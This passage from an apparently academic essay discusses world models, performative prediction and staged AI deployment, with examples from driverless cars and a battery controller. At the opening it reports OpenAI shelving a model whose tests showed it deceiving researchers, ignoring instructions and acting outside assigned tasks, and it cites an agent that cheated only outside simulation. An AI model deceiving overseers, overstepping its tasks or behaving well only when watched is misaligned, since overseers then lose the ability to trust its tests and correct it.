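Institutions also respond to how they expect an AI to behave, and they can prevent it from acting at all. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to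 launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

No customer had used the AI yet, so the company relied on its behavior in tests to judge what it would do after release. A world model that begins at release cannot represent the company's decision, because its history is empty and the policy never acts. A world model that begins with the tests can represent the decision in the ordinary way, with the AI's answers as actions and its release as a possible result.

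Starting earlier also shows how such decisions can go wrong. If a policy behaves well only in tests, like the agent described above that cheated only outside the simulation, the company would respond correctly to the test results and still be wrong about the policy.

### Deploying in stages

When nobody can predict how people will respond to an AI, engineers can release it to a few users, measure what changes and verify it again before expanding the release. Each stage shows part of how people really respond to the policy, which a simulation isn't guaranteed to do. Ordinary statistical methods may not work on the resulting data, because they assume that the system under study doesn't alter its own data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for calculating valid margins of error when it does.

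The main objection is that people's early responses may not predict later ones, partly because people can't yet recognise the system. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that pedestrians who can't tell which cars are driverless may keep waiting.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1%. Human drivers fail to stop 5% of the time, and driverless cars always stop. If the cars look alike and a share s of them is driverless, the chance that a car fails to stop is 5% × (1 − s), which is below 1% only when s is above 80%. A trial in which a tenth or even half of the cars were driverless would therefore show no change in the pedestrian's behavior.

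Another reason is that a larger deployment reaches new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars kept encountering unexpected situations as the company expanded to 15 American cities. People also keep learning, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that drivers may change their habits as driverless cars become common, and that the long-term data needed to study this don't exist at scale.

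Perdomo and colleagues exclude such changes by assuming that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) drops this assumption and lets each new environment depend on both the policy and the previous environment. In the battery example, suppose the operator closes a tenth of the remaining reserve plants each year, and the blackout risk on a strained grid rises from 0.01 towards 0.03 in proportion to the total share closed.

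| Years since deployment | Blackout risk when discharging under strain | Three-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 |
| 1 | 0.0120 | 0.0043 |
| 2 | 0.0138 | 0.00497 |
| 3 | 0.0154 | 0.0056 |

The controller would still be within its limit at the end of a two-year trial but would exceed it in the third year. Repeating the check every year doesn't help if engineers check only whether the risk is acceptable today, because the verdict has to remain true until the next check. If they know that the risk under strain can rise by at most 0.002 in a year, they should renew approval only when the current figure plus 0.002 is no more than 0.0139. Under this rule, they would approve the first year but not the second, and so stop before the limit was exceeded.

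This method requires a limit on how fast people can respond, which is a weaker requirement than predicting what they will eventually do. The operator's reasoning doesn't provide such a limit, because an operator who reads the code could close the whole plant in a day. A contract requiring a year's notice before any closure would provide one, and would give the engineers time to replace the controller or verify it again for when the plant is closed.
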